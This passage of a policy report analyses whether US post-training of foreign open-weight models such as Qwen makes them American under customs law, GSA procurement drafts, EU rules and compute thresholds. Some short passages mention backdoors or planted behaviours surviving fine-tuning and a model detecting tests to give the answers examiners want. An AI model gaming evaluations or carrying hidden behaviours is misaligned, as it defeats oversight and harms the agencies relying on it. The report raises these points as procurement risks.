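The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the US government, has come closest to proposing this approach for AI. Its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* responded to draft contract terms from the General Services Administration that would require "American AI". The coalition complained that nobody could tell what "developed and produced in the United States" meant for a system with any foreign component, or one whose workforce was split equally between two countries. It mainly suggested asking who controls the model and where the weights run, and added in one sentence that such a standard could incorporate the existing country-of-origin tests for products. It didn't explain how those tests would apply to weights, and the software rulings don't discuss AI models, so what follows is an inference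 from the rulings, not a position that Customs or the coalition has taken.

The argument is easiest to make for a model that has only been pretrained. Most customers have little use for such a model until post-training teaches it to answer questions or edit code, much as programming turned a blank chip into a working memory. The developer does this by changing numbers inside the model file. As with the PROM, the change is invisible but easy to detect by testing, and in a model it can also be detected by comparing the weights.

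The domestic developer adds only about a sixth of the foreign developer's original compute in case B, and far less in case A. An opponent would cite this gap, but the government made a similar comparison in *Data General* and lost. The court gave weight to the time and expertise behind the pattern on the master chip, even though programming each chip took little time. Much of the effort in post-training also comes before the run, when staff write example answers, build practice tasks and decide how to grade the model's attempts. The simulated editing sessions that Cursor built for Composer 2 are a fair equivalent of the master chip.

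A developer needs to show a change in only one of name, character or use. A new name is easy to show. NVIDIA's version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, is called OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B. But a new name is poor evidence by itself. Peterson reports that courts generally consider it the least persuasive of the three, and that in 2022 one court accepted that some products had new names but still wanted a trial on character and use. The developer would have a stronger case if buyers treated the base model and the fine-tuned one as different kinds of product, for instance if programmers looked for one and chatbot builders looked for the other.

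For character, the developer would cite the court's finding that a chip's essence was its pattern of connections. A model's weights are arguably its pattern of connections, because they determine how strongly each part of a calculation affects the next. The developers in cases B and C let training change all the weights. The argument is weaker in case A, because the developer left the foreign weights unchanged and added a small adapter beside them. That developer would have to rely on use. If the imported model could only chat and the adapted one can reliably code insurance claims, the adapter has given it a new use with very little training.

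The build rulings also help answer the objection that the model still contains most of what the foreign developer put in. A compiler translates the programmer's instructions without replacing them, so a flaw written in India would normally still be there after a build in Virginia. Customs nonetheless found that each build produced a new article. A developer can therefore concede that its model inherits most of its abilities from Qwen and still claim a new legal origin. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that source code can't run until someone compiles it, whereas imported weights already work.

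Case D, whose developer trained new weights on a foreign model's answers, is simpler under this test than under the order against DeepSeek. The foreign material is a collection of text, and the product is a working model. If a domestic developer trained all of the weights from random starting values, few people would dispute that it had made a new and different article.

### Why domestic work might deserve a domestic label

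The main policy reason for this view is that it rewards companies for working domestically. Under a lineage rule, a company that spends $50 million on continued pretraining in Texas gets the same label as one that only renames the model. The first company trains engineers and buys computing time in the United States, and it would have more reason to do so if the work could give it access to federal contracts.

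A similar argument came up in a dispute over tariffs on Chinese goods. Cyber Power, a Taiwanese maker of backup power supplies, moved some of its production from China to the Philippines after the tariffs began in 2018. Customs still wanted to treat the products as Chinese because they contained Chinese circuit boards. In the 2022 opinion that Peterson quotes, the Court of International Trade said the tariffs were meant to loosen ties with China's economy, as Cyber Power had done at considerable cost. Calling its products Chinese would have penalised it for responding as intended. The judge was sending the case to trial, so the remarks support the argument but don't settle it.

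Supporters can also appeal to consistency. The same test applies to chips, brushes and ordinary software, so a separate rule for models would need a justification. Peterson, who thinks the test is bad but better than the alternatives, values it because business people can usually apply it without going through their accounts. A rule based on shares of cost would require them to do so, and someone would still have to choose the percentage. Under non-binding international principles, countries should apply the same origin rules for all ordinary purposes and shouldn't use them to pursue trade objectives. A lineage rule for Chinese models would be hard to reconcile with these principles if Congress presented it as a rule of origin, but Congress could avoid the problem by calling it a security restriction.

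Customs has been less predictable than one would expect from these arguments. Peterson complains that officials often set aside name, character and use, and ask instead whether the processing was complex enough or where the "essential" component came from. Under the second approach, that component could easily be the imported weights. He also considers it unsettled whether loading the software that makes a device work should change the device's origin, and whether it should matter if the code came from another country. He proposes that Customs answer such questions through formal rulemaking, after studying the technology with outside experts.

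The software rulings also weaken the claim that the test rewards domestic work. Under these rulings, software counts as American if the company carries out one particular step in the United States, however little work that step involves. e-Lock did all its programming in Malaysia, and Customs still ruled that its software was American. The company's ownership is also irrelevant under the test. If post-training counts as a transformation, Alibaba could run the last stage of Qwen's training on rented servers in Virginia and ask Customs to rule that the model was American.

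## The view that control and evidence matter more than nationality

Some researchers and contractors think a buyer should start from the harm it wants to avoid and look for the fact relevant to that harm, which they argue is seldom the model's nationality. One reason is that if Alibaba could make Qwen legally American by finishing its training in Virginia, a buyer would learn almost nothing about the model from the American label. Another is that a lineage label stays the same whether a company runs Qwen on its own servers or sends every prompt to Alibaba.

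### Six facts behind one label

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of this argument in *Models don't have passports*. They work for Cisco, which sells networking and security products, and VAIL, a company that identifies models from their behaviour. They separate six kinds of fact that people tend to group together as "origin". The six can diverge widely in a single model, as they do in NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B.

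| Kind of fact | What a buyer would ask | Answer for NVIDIA's model |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released and licensed it? | NVIDIA released it, and Alibaba developed the base |
| Weight provenance | Which earlier weights does it descend from? | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Data provenance | Where did the training data come from? | Programming questions, plus whatever Alibaba used |
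| Influence of other models | Which models wrote or graded training data? | DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers |
| Operational control | Who hosts it, updates it and can switch it off? | Whoever runs the downloaded copy |
| Behaviour | Which other models does it act like? | Only measurement can tell |

The operator could be a hospital in Ohio, so no single country describes all six.

Data leakage depends on who runs the server. DeepSeek receives a company's prompts if the company uses its online service, but not if the company rents DeepSeek-R1 from an American cloud provider or runs the weights on its own servers. Weights are numbers in a file and can't send data anywhere by themselves, but the software around them sometimes can, particularly if it lets the model browse the web or run commands. A careful operator therefore also limits which outside addresses that software can reach, even when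 the model is American.

Legal compulsion also depends on control, because a government can force a company to hand over only data that the company holds. The nationality that matters here is that of the operator and its owners.

A model's lineage, training data and any teacher models are relevant to what behaviour it may have inherited, but Chang and colleagues stress that separate security and behavioural tests are needed to show whether it actually inherited a fault. A buyer worried about depending on a supplier needs other facts, such as the licence terms and how long a replacement would take.

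Cisco and VAIL built the tools they tested in the paper, and they stand to gain if buyers start checking models this way. The tools detected traces of Qwen in NVIDIA models known to descend from it. But the argument doesn't rest on those measurements, and people without that interest have made similar arguments. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Yale Law School and the think tank New America, has long made one about personal data. She favours strict privacy and security rules for every company that holds Americans' data, because rules aimed only at Chinese companies leave the same data open to theft or to sale by American brokers.

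### The American-only draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the US government, has tried to put such concerns into contract language. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause on AI through the process it uses to update its standing supplier contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that this bypassed the usual rulemaking and left little time for comment. The clause covered AI that companies sold to the government and, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains, AI that contractors used to do their work.

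GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to use only American AI systems, which it defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited foreign AI systems, including any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

The ban on components would probably disqualify an American fine-tune of Qwen, even though its developer could argue that the finished model meets the definition because the work that made it a product took place in the United States. If the developer kept its adapter in a separate file, Qwen's weights would plainly be a foreign component. If it had retrained all the weights, it could say that Qwen was a raw material rather than a component, but GSA hadn't defined "component", and a cautious contractor would not have relied on that argument.

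The ban would also have excluded a fine-tune of a model from Mistral, a French company, on the same terms as a fine-tune of Qwen, so it was not specific to hostile governments.

The Coalition for Government Procurement, which also complained that the phrase "developed and produced" was undefined, raised awkward cases with GSA, including a company with its headquarters in the United States and its model abroad, and a foreign company with substantial American business. The coalition doubted that a contractor could vouch for every component from chips to training data, and it warned that foreign regulators might cite the rule to justify keeping American products out. It proposed a test based on control and hosting instead, five months before Cisco and VAIL published their paper.

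### What GSA changed in June

GSA published a rewritten draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether formal rulemaking or a "deviation" would follow. A deviation is a departure from the standard purchasing rules that an agency can adopt more quickly.

The new draft covered only language models that process government data, and it dropped the American-only rule. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, summarise what replaced it. Contractors would have to "maximize use" of models that meet three criteria:

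- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to its law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data or of details that would compromise the model. Entities under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government may not develop or operate the core model, data storage or output components. The draft takes its adversaries from a Commerce Department list that includes China.
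- Incidental foreign-developed components are acceptable if they don't introduce security risks or foreign control.

The third criterion comes closest to the approach that Cisco and VAIL favour. Contractors would assess such components by "objective criteria such as ownership, control, hosting, and security posture", as quoted in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (the same coalition under a longer name). The draft lists open-source components as one example.

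Other provisions dealt with control after the sale. A contractor would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, including any change made to comply with a foreign law. It would have seven days to report a change that made the model less safe or less truthful. GSA also asked commenters whether the clause did enough about foreign owners who might covertly alter a model while the company named in the contract stayed the same.

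### An American fine-tune of Qwen under the June draft

Suppose a company in Virginia fine-tunes Qwen, runs it in an American data centre that meets federal security standards, and sells it to an agency. Alibaba can't see the agency's data, alter the model or switch it off. The company has done everything GSA could ask on control and hosting.

It would probably still fail. The draft's bar covers entities that "developed" a core model as well as those that operate one, as ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) points out on behalf of small software companies. Alibaba developed Qwen's original weights, and GSA could easily argue that Alibaba is subject to Beijing's influence. The company that fine-tuned Qwen could reply that it developed the core model itself, much as a contractor using R1 1776 might under section 1532. That reply is weaker here because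 the June draft covers the model's components as well as the finished product. The exception for incidental components wouldn't help either, because the base weights are hardly incidental to a fine-tuned model and the exception doesn't override the bar on adversaries.

The words "maximize use" sound more like a strong preference than a ban, but ACT treats them as a ban. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for large software companies, goes further and says the draft would disqualify an American system built on an open-weight model even if the company did the rest of the work in the United States and hosted the data securely. That overstates the problem for models from friendly countries. A fine-tune of a Mistral model would escape the bar on adversaries, though its seller would still have to show that an American company had "developed" it and might have to argue that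 Mistral's weights were incidental.

GSA moved only partway towards a control test. It added tests of hosting and control but kept the lineage rule, narrowing it from all foreign countries to a short list of adversaries. The result would probably be the same as in March for the many American models built on Qwen.

The clause would exempt a language model inside a "common commercial product", such as a word processor. The same Qwen derivative might therefore be unacceptable as a chatbot but exempt as a writing aid, even if both handled the same documents. ACT suggests that ChatGPT might be common enough to be exempt, which would leave the strictest terms for small companies with specialised models.

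### Who should carry the duties

The June draft would pass obligations down the supply chain to anyone who develops, operates, adapts or provides the model. ACT reads "developer" as including a company that only publishes open weights. A contractor using Qwen might then need Alibaba to accept GSA's terms, or to sign a statement that it had met them. Alibaba has no contract with the contractor and no reason to do either. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. Alston & Bird (2026) reports that speakers at GSA's public session on 14 July said the duties should apply to whoever handles government data.

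Excusing the publisher makes sense for duties such as encrypting users' data, deleting it and reporting breaches, because a company that only published a file never sees that data and can't carry them out. But only the publisher knows how it trained the base model, so excusing it from every duty would leave nobody accountable for what went into the weights.

The Business Software Alliance wants GSA to permit any foreign open-weight model that meets existing federal rules on security and data protection. Its best argument is that the draft sets no limit on how far back to trace a model's ancestry. Fine-tuning, distillation and machine-written training data can each leave a different amount of foreign influence, so a contractor, a purchasing officer and an auditor might each reach a different conclusion about the same model's origin. The alliance also says that routine development hides a model's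 ancestry and that analysing the weights may not establish it. Cisco, a member of the alliance, is more hopeful about such analysis in its own paper, but also accepts that similar weights don't prove that one model was derived from another.

All these groups represent companies that sell to the government, and many would like to keep using cheap open-weight models. That is a reason to discount their estimates of the burden, but not their complaint about the missing endpoint, which anyone can check against the text.

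### What a control test misses

If a base model wrote insecure code whenever a prompt mentioned a particular agency, that agency would still get insecure code if the model were hosted in Virginia. Chang and colleagues accept this. They cite experiments in which deliberately planted behaviours survived later training, and they conclude that neither a new publisher nor further post-training shows that a model is independent of its base. They propose using records of lineage, inspection of the weights, and tests as evidence instead.

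Such evidence may be hard to get. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says contractors can't supply documents about a model's training or internal testing when the developer keeps them private. An alternative is to test the system directly. Both GSA drafts would let the government run its own tests on the system as its staff use it, without revealing the questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass. But speakers at the July session warned that a model may detect that it is being tested and give the answers the examiners want.

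An agency that holds a model's open weights can test the model for months, inspect its internals, and know that the version in use is the version it tested. Contractors who rent a closed American model often can't do this, and the coalition says they frequently learn of changes only if the vendor publishes release notes. If missing evidence is a reason to reject a model, it counts against some American products as well. But US courts and investigators can reach an American vendor's staff and records if something goes wrong, an advantage Alibaba doesn't offer.

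The harder problem is a planted behaviour that no available test would reveal. A buyer who takes that risk seriously has to consider the model's lineage, so even someone who started out rejecting country labels might refuse a Chinese base model for a weapons system. The case for relying on control and evidence is much stronger where staff can check the model's work.

### Why a country label might still be useful

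Labels are easy to administer because a purchasing officer can check a country against a list in a minute. The June criteria would have required contractors to assess any foreign components and document the result. Letson and colleagues expect this approach to give companies more flexibility but also more work.

A label that reflects lineage requires much the same records that Cisco and VAIL recommend, so it saves less than it appears to. It avoids the cost of testing, but relying on it means rejecting sound models along with unsound ones. A government with few experts might reasonably accept that tradeoff for its most sensitive systems.

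It could also use nationality to decide which models to examine more closely. Federal purchasing rules already allow something similar. Template text published by the Department of Energy (2025) lists foreign control or influence as one supply-chain risk among several, including the laws of any country where a supplier has its headquarters. Officials would weigh that risk alongside where the product will run and what it could damage.

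Sanctions and industrial policy can target a supplier because of its nationality, without evidence that its product is dangerous. In a July 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, told purchasing officers to treat Alibaba as a "Chinese military company", except for purposes the memo deals with separately. No test of how Alibaba's Qwen models behave could change that status. Chang and colleagues accept that governments may base such policies directly on a company's home country, and object only to treating it as evidence about the model.

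Open weights make it less clear what these policies achieve. Refusing to buy from a company normally denies it money, but Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing for their models. Avoiding Qwen would mainly deprive Alibaba of influence, outside developers who improve its models, and customers who might later pay for a successor. It would also leave more of the market to American developers. A government may decide that these effects justify paying more for a weaker model, as it does when it buys domestic steel. It would then have to decide whether an American company that retrains Qwen belongs to the industry it wants to support.

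## Would post-training count as a substantial transformation?

The customs rulings that favour domestic developers involved blank chips and uncompiled source code, which couldn't do their job until someone in the United States had worked on them. An imported model can usually do its job already. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, could answer questions and write code before NVIDIA trained it further. Customs has refused to find a transformation when a company merely adapted something that already worked, and those refusals are the main obstacle for a developer who wants a post-trained model to count as American in origin.

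### Reprogramming a device that already works

AddOn, an American company, buys network transceivers from China or elsewhere in Asia. These are small modules that plug into network equipment and send and receive data over copper or fibre cables. AddOn's engineers write software in the United States, and the company loads it onto the modules there so that they work with particular manufacturers' equipment. More than 95% of the modules arrive blank. The rest arrive with a generic program, which AddOn replaces with its own.

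Customs treated the blank and preprogrammed modules differently in a letter printed in the Federal Register's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Certain Network Cables and Transceivers* (2016). The blank modules couldn't work as network devices, so AddOn's software made them American products. The preprogrammed ones could already do generic networking, but not on the proprietary networks that AddOn's customers used. Customs held that making them work on those networks didn't change their name, character or use, so their origin remained Asian. The summary at the top of the notice misleadingly gives China as the origin of all the products and cites a different ruling number. The reasoning and the split result are in the letter below it.

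The ruling weakens the argument that a company substantially transforms a working chat model by fine-tuning it to handle insurance claims, because the company, like AddOn, is adapting a generally capable product to its customers' needs. AddOn even replaced the entire generic program, whereas fine-tuning starts from the imported weights and usually changes each of them only slightly.

An earlier ruling on tape drives, which the letter describes, is more favourable to developers. Customs found no transformation in drives that arrived with the manufacturer's own firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. It did find one in drives that arrived with universal firmware meant only for testing and diagnostics, because they needed the manufacturer's firmware before a network could recognise and control them. An import that runs some code can therefore still count as unfinished, and the same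 reasoning might apply to a model that has only been pretrained. The argument is much weaker for a model that its foreign developer has already post-trained, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Customs was stricter about notebook computers in a ruling a year earlier (Federal Register, 2015). Hewlett-Packard asked about several ways of making its EliteBook, including one in which workers assembled all the hardware in one country and loaded the operating system and the BIOS, the program that starts the machine, in another. The notebook couldn't function without the BIOS, but Customs still found that loading the software didn't substantially transform it. Customs reasoned that downloading software isn't programming, which involves "writing, testing and implementing code" to make a computer work in a certain way. It reached the same result when the loading took place in the country where Hewlett-Packard had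 written the BIOS.

A more recent ruling gives more weight to where the software was written. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Network Security Device; Country of Origin; Marking; 9802.00.50; 9802.00.80* (2025) concerns a device that has an American motherboard but is assembled and loaded with software in Taiwan. The device remains American if the software was written in the United States, but if it was written in Taiwan, the writing, loading and assembly together make the device Taiwanese.

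A developer who wants an American origin should therefore design the post-training and run it in the United States. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the battery company Energizer wrote the software for a military flashlight in the United States but sent it to China to be loaded onto the circuits. The agency ruled that the flashlight was Chinese. A company that plans its training in California but runs it on rented chips in Malaysia would have a similar weakness in its claim to American origin.

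### Predetermined use

Courts have been reluctant to find a new use when an import already had a settled purpose. In *National Hand Tool* (1992), a company imported parts for sockets and wrench handles from Taiwan, most already in their final shape. It heat-treated them to strengthen the steel, cleaned and plated them, and assembled some. The court held that they were still Taiwanese, because their form was the same and their use had been clear on arrival. It added that a predetermined use doesn't automatically rule out a transformation. Some post-training resembles heat treatment, in that both make invisible changes that improve a product at a job it could already do.

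Energizer challenged the flashlight ruling in court and lost. In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States*, Barnett (2016) gave the Court of International Trade's first interpretation of the substantial transformation test under the Trade Agreements Act. Energizer assembled the flashlight in Vermont from about 50 parts, nearly all of them Chinese, in a little over seven minutes. American production accounted for 45% of the $23.55 cost, but the judge considered the cost figures immaterial. According to the National Law Review, the parts kept their names, shape and material. The court also found that they had "a pre-determined end-use at the time of importation" (quoted by GW Thompson Law).

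A model developer can distinguish its case from Energizer's, whose suppliers had designed almost every part for that one flashlight. Alibaba didn't design Qwen for NVIDIA's coding model, and other developers adapt the same weights to medicine, translation or customer support. An opponent would describe the use more broadly, as answering text with text, which post-training doesn't change. The outcome may depend on which description officials choose. In the transceiver ruling, they described the use broadly, as generic networking, and ruled against AddOn on its preprogrammed modules.

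The strongest judicial criticism of the *Energizer* approach came in the dispute over Cyber Power's backup power supplies. In 2022 the court observed that if a part's predetermined use ruled out a transformation, assembly could never produce one, because every part has an intended use. After the trial, the court again refused to decide origin by looking only at a product's "essence" or at each part separately (Gordon, 2023, *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States*). This helps developers, because the imported weights are the obvious candidate for a post-trained model's essence.

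Customs has nevertheless kept using the idea. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2025) ruled that a satellite-positioning receiver was American partly because its American main board gave it its "essential character".

Cyber Power still lost on five of its six products. The judge held that its move away from China couldn't make up for a lack of proof. Most of its flowcharts and manuals were undated, and they described how the factory was supposed to work without showing what workers had done to the goods in dispute. Cyber Power won on the one model for which work orders traced a batch of 1,440 circuit boards through production in the Philippines. Trade Law Daily (2023) reports that the new names of the other products weren't enough. A developer with dated training logs and copies of the weights from before and after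 training would have much better evidence than Cyber Power had.

Abad and Hok (2023), trade advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, doubt that the decision will change many outcomes. They point out that assembly may never count as a transformation if officials ask whether each part's intended use has changed. It may always count if officials instead compare each part with the finished product, because a part generally can't do what the whole does.

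Post-training avoids some of this difficulty because the developer alters one imported article instead of combining many. But courts have also reached different conclusions about processing a single material. In cases Peterson cites, galvanising steel sheet was a substantial transformation, but drawing steel rod into wire and turning frozen concentrate back into orange juice were not.

### Is training closer to programming or to downloading?

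Post-training fits Customs' description of programming well, because the developer designs the training, runs it and tests the result. Loading a finished operating system involves none of this work. Training also changes the imported weights.

Cisco relied on a similar distinction when it asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection to determine the origin of an Ethernet switch, a device that connects computers on a network. The circuit boards came from China, and Cisco planned to finish the switch in Mexico with software and configuration data written in the United States. Cisco argued that the configuration data completed the hardware by changing the connections inside the chips, while the operating system only ran on the finished hardware. The agency's *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin of Ethernet Switch; Substantial Transformation* (2018) accepted Mexico as the origin, based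 on an older ruling and on the assembly, loading, configuration and testing taken together. The agency did not say whether Cisco's distinction was sound. If it is, full fine-tuning resembles the configuration data, and a separate adapter is closer to the operating system.

The best authority for developers is C.S.D. 84-85, a 1984 customs decision on EPROMs, which are erasable, reprogrammable memory chips. Customs said that "programming (or reprogramming)" such a chip makes it a new article and a product of the country where this happens. A reprogrammed chip may already have worked, so the decision undercuts the idea that a working import can't be transformed. Customs quoted the decision in both the notebook and transceiver rulings, but then refused to credit AddOn's reprogramming of working transceivers and didn't reconcile the two conclusions.

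They may be consistent with each other because an EPROM has no function apart from the information it stores. New contents therefore make it a different memory, whereas a transceiver with new software is still a transceiver. On this reading, a weights file should be treated like the EPROM because it consists only of stored numbers.

However, the comparison also fails because a user erases an EPROM before reprogramming it, so the new contents don't depend on the old ones. Post-training starts from the old weights, and most of what the finished model can do comes from them. A developer who erased the imported weights and trained new ones would be in case D.

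Overall, post-training is much closer to programming than to downloading. That removes one objection, but the developer must still show that post-training produced a new article.

### Applying the test to the four cases

The likely result depends on both what was imported and what the domestic developer did to it. The table gives the most likely Customs ruling for each case, assuming all the domestic work took place in the United States.

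| Case | If the import was fresh from pretraining | If the import already worked as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A: small adapter | Could go either way | Very probably foreign |
| B: reinforcement learning for coding | Probably domestic | Somewhat more likely foreign |
| C: continued pretraining on 6 trillion tokens | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| D: new weights trained on foreign outputs | Almost certainly domestic | Almost certainly domestic |

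Only the judgements about case D and about an adapter on a working assistant deserve high confidence. The precedents on reprogramming conflict, and they concern devices and ordinary software. Even the 2025 ruling on the network security device that uses AI to monitor networks depended on the device's motherboard and basic software. A developer who wanted certainty about weights would have to request a ruling on its own model.

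Developer A's best argument is that Customs credited AddOn with making its blank transceivers work, even though all the hardware was foreign. An adapter could similarly make a model that had only been pretrained useful. But Customs also noted that AddOn had developed its software over many years at significant cost, so the argument would be weaker for an adapter that took little work to design.

The argument is much weaker if the imported model could already follow instructions. An opponent could also cite *Uniroyal* (1982), in which an American company attached soles to imported shoe uppers. The court found that the upper was the essence of the shoe and that attaching the sole took only a small fraction of the time and cost of making the upper. Shipping the adapter separately would weaken the argument further, because a customer could remove it and be left with the foreign model. When Customs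 counted the programming of a security card toward a substantial transformation in 1995, it noted that the change was permanent.

Tenet, a model from the American legal AI company Harvey, is a close commercial counterpart to Case B. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Harvey trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 1,750 simulated legal work environments over roughly two months. Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many legal tasks as K3. Harvey could argue that it turned K3, a material for developers, into a finished product for law firms. Peterson notes that some courts have treated a change from a "producer's good" to a "consumer good" as evidence of a transformation.

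An opponent could cite the same results. K3 could already complete more than half as many tasks as Tenet, and Harvey's gain in drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts was only about 20%. This looks like a large improvement in an existing use, like strengthening a wrench. Harvey would have a better claim if K3 had been unable to do the work. The same problem would arise for a coding model in case B, because most imported assistants can already write code.

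Case C uses more than twice as much computing as case B, but the argument that it gives the model a new use may be weaker. If the developer trains on general text, the model is general-purpose both before and after. Like Anheuser-Busch's treatment of its corks, the training is a lot of work that may not produce a new article.

The developer would have to argue that the model's character changed, citing the changed weights and any abilities the base model lacked. It could also cite the 2025 ruling on the satellite-positioning receiver, in which Customs listed the extent of processing, the resources spent on design, and the skill of the workers among the factors it considers. The case would be stronger if the 6 trillion tokens gave the model a new use, such as working in a language it could barely handle before. The argument is stronger for Composer 2 than for either B or C, because Cursor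 used both kinds of training and aimed them at programming.

Case D is easy because its only foreign material is text. Inkling, the first open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, is partly similar. According to 吴, the company didn't start from a Chinese model, but it based much of the design on DeepSeek V3 and used outputs from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models for its first round of fine-tuning. Neither fact should matter under this test. A borrowed design isn't a foreign material in the finished article, and the company turned the outputs into something quite different. A developer that trained an existing Chinese model on another model's outputs would be in a much weaker position, since its starting weights would still be foreign.

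A developer who expects Customs to treat its post-trained weights as foreign might do better by selling an application. If it builds an insurance program in Virginia that includes Qwen's weights, the software-build rulings suggest that the whole program could be American. The weights would be one of its materials, like e-Lock's Malaysian source code. This isn't certain, because Customs could object that a software build doesn't compile the weights, which remain a separate and recognisable file. But this approach may be safer than relying on post-training, and it doesn't require the developer to train the model.

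### Downloads and hosted models

All of this assumes that the model is an article to which the test applies. When a company downloads Qwen, there is no shipment for Customs to inspect or label. The US tariff schedule also exempts telecommunications transmissions, so the company owes no duty on the download. The question of origin would normally arise later, when the company tries to sell its version of the model to the government.

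Even then, the government might be buying a service. As Barnett notes, the Trade Agreements Act covers any eligible "product or service", but its substantial transformation rule applies only to an "article". Customs has applied that rule to downloadable software, so it would probably also apply it to a weights file that an agency installs on its own servers.

An agency that pays to send prompts to a company's servers is more likely buying a service. Federal purchasing rules assign a service to the country where the firm providing it is established. An American company's hosted version of Qwen would then be an American service even if the company had done no post-training, and a Chinese company's service would be Chinese even if it ran an American model. The transformation test would be irrelevant, though security rules such as section 1532 could still block a purchase.

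Many contracts combine products and services, and the classification matters because the same fine-tuned model could be foreign if an agency installs it but American if the agency rents access to it. When an agency buys a product, the purchasing rules count incidental services towards its value, as long as they aren't worth more than the product itself. A weights file with some technical support would therefore normally still be a product. A subscription that includes both hosted access and a downloadable model is harder to classify, and the agency would have to decide what it was mainly buying.

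### The European Union's test

The EU uses a related test for ordinary trade purposes. Under article 60 of the Union Customs Code, goods made in more than one country originate where they underwent their last substantial processing. That processing must be economically justified, take place in a business equipped for it, and either result in a new product or represent "an important stage of manufacture".

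The last alternative could help developers because a product can qualify without becoming something new. Reinforcement learning and continued pretraining are important stages in making a model, and a company with its own engineers and computing facilities is equipped to carry them out. B and C therefore look somewhat stronger under the EU's wording than under the American test.

European courts have nonetheless read "substantial" fairly strictly. In 1977 the Court of Justice held that cleaning and grinding casein, a milk protein, wasn't enough, and that processing must give the product properties and a composition of its own that it lacked before. A small adapter might fail that test, but Case D should pass it easily.

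The requirement of economic justification is also stricter than anything in the American test. If a company moves its processing mainly to avoid a trade measure, the EU can disregard the new origin. When the EU imposed extra tariffs on American motorcycles, Harley-Davidson moved production for the European market to Thailand, and it later lost a court case on this point. The EU could likewise disregard the new origin if a developer fine-tuned a Chinese model in Germany only to escape a measure against Chinese goods. It would be hard to accuse a developer of avoidance if it did the work there to serve German hospitals.

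The EU can also write detailed rules for particular products. Peterson cites a 2021 decision in which the Court of Justice upheld such rules for solar panels. A rule for models could specify which kinds of training count, but it would have little effect on downloaded weights, because the customs code deals with goods. It also wouldn't bind the United States. Countries tried and failed for about eight years to agree on common rules of origin for ordinary trade, so a post-trained model could be American under US rules and Chinese under another country's.

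### Legal origin and hidden defects

Neither the American nor the European test requires officials to look for hidden defects. Customs could declare AddOn's blank transceivers American without inspecting the Asian hardware for a concealed circuit. It could also call a coding model American because of its new use, even if a backdoor in the imported weights had survived the coding training.

The test could also penalise a developer that made a model safer. Suppose a company spent a year finding and removing a backdoor from Qwen and changed nothing else. The cleaned model would have the same character and use that buyers thought the original had, so the company would have a weak case for American origin. A company that taught the model to process insurance claims might have a stronger case, even if the work cost less.

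A ruling that a fine-tuned model is American could also leave buyers less informed about its lineage. Peterson explains that the main US labelling law requires sellers to disclose the origin of an imported article, but not of the materials used to make it. Congress has passed separate laws where it wanted more disclosure, including one on the origin of car parts and another on minerals from conflict zones. It could similarly require sellers to name a model's base weights, whatever Customs decides about the finished model's origin.

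## Rules that measure how much change makes a new model

The substantial transformation test sets no minimum amount of work. AI rules have more often set a number, usually an amount of computing. A European guideline, a US export rule and a California bill each did so, but none of them was about where a model comes from. South Korea did assess models' origin, in a contest for government support, but it didn't take computing into account.

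### Counting the operations

For a dense model, engineers usually estimate training compute, in operations, as

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The invented base model has 32 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9×10²⁴ operations. A third of that is about 9.6×10²³.

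| Case | Operations added | Share of the original training | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small adapter | At most 1.9×10¹⁹ | 0.0007% | No |
| B: reinforcement learning | 5×10²³ | 17% | No |
| C: continued pretraining | 1.15×10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |
| D: new weights | No base weights to add to | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Developer A would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third, which is 50,000 times as many as it used.

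A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Developer B's total is what a thousand NVIDIA H100 chips would do in about 12 days at half their top speed. If the two methods give very different answers, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something.

### The European one-third threshold

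The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act accepts that a company can fine-tune one model into a new one, but it doesn't say when this has happened. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025, full text reproduced by PPC Land, 2025) state that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. C meets this criterion, but B doesn't.

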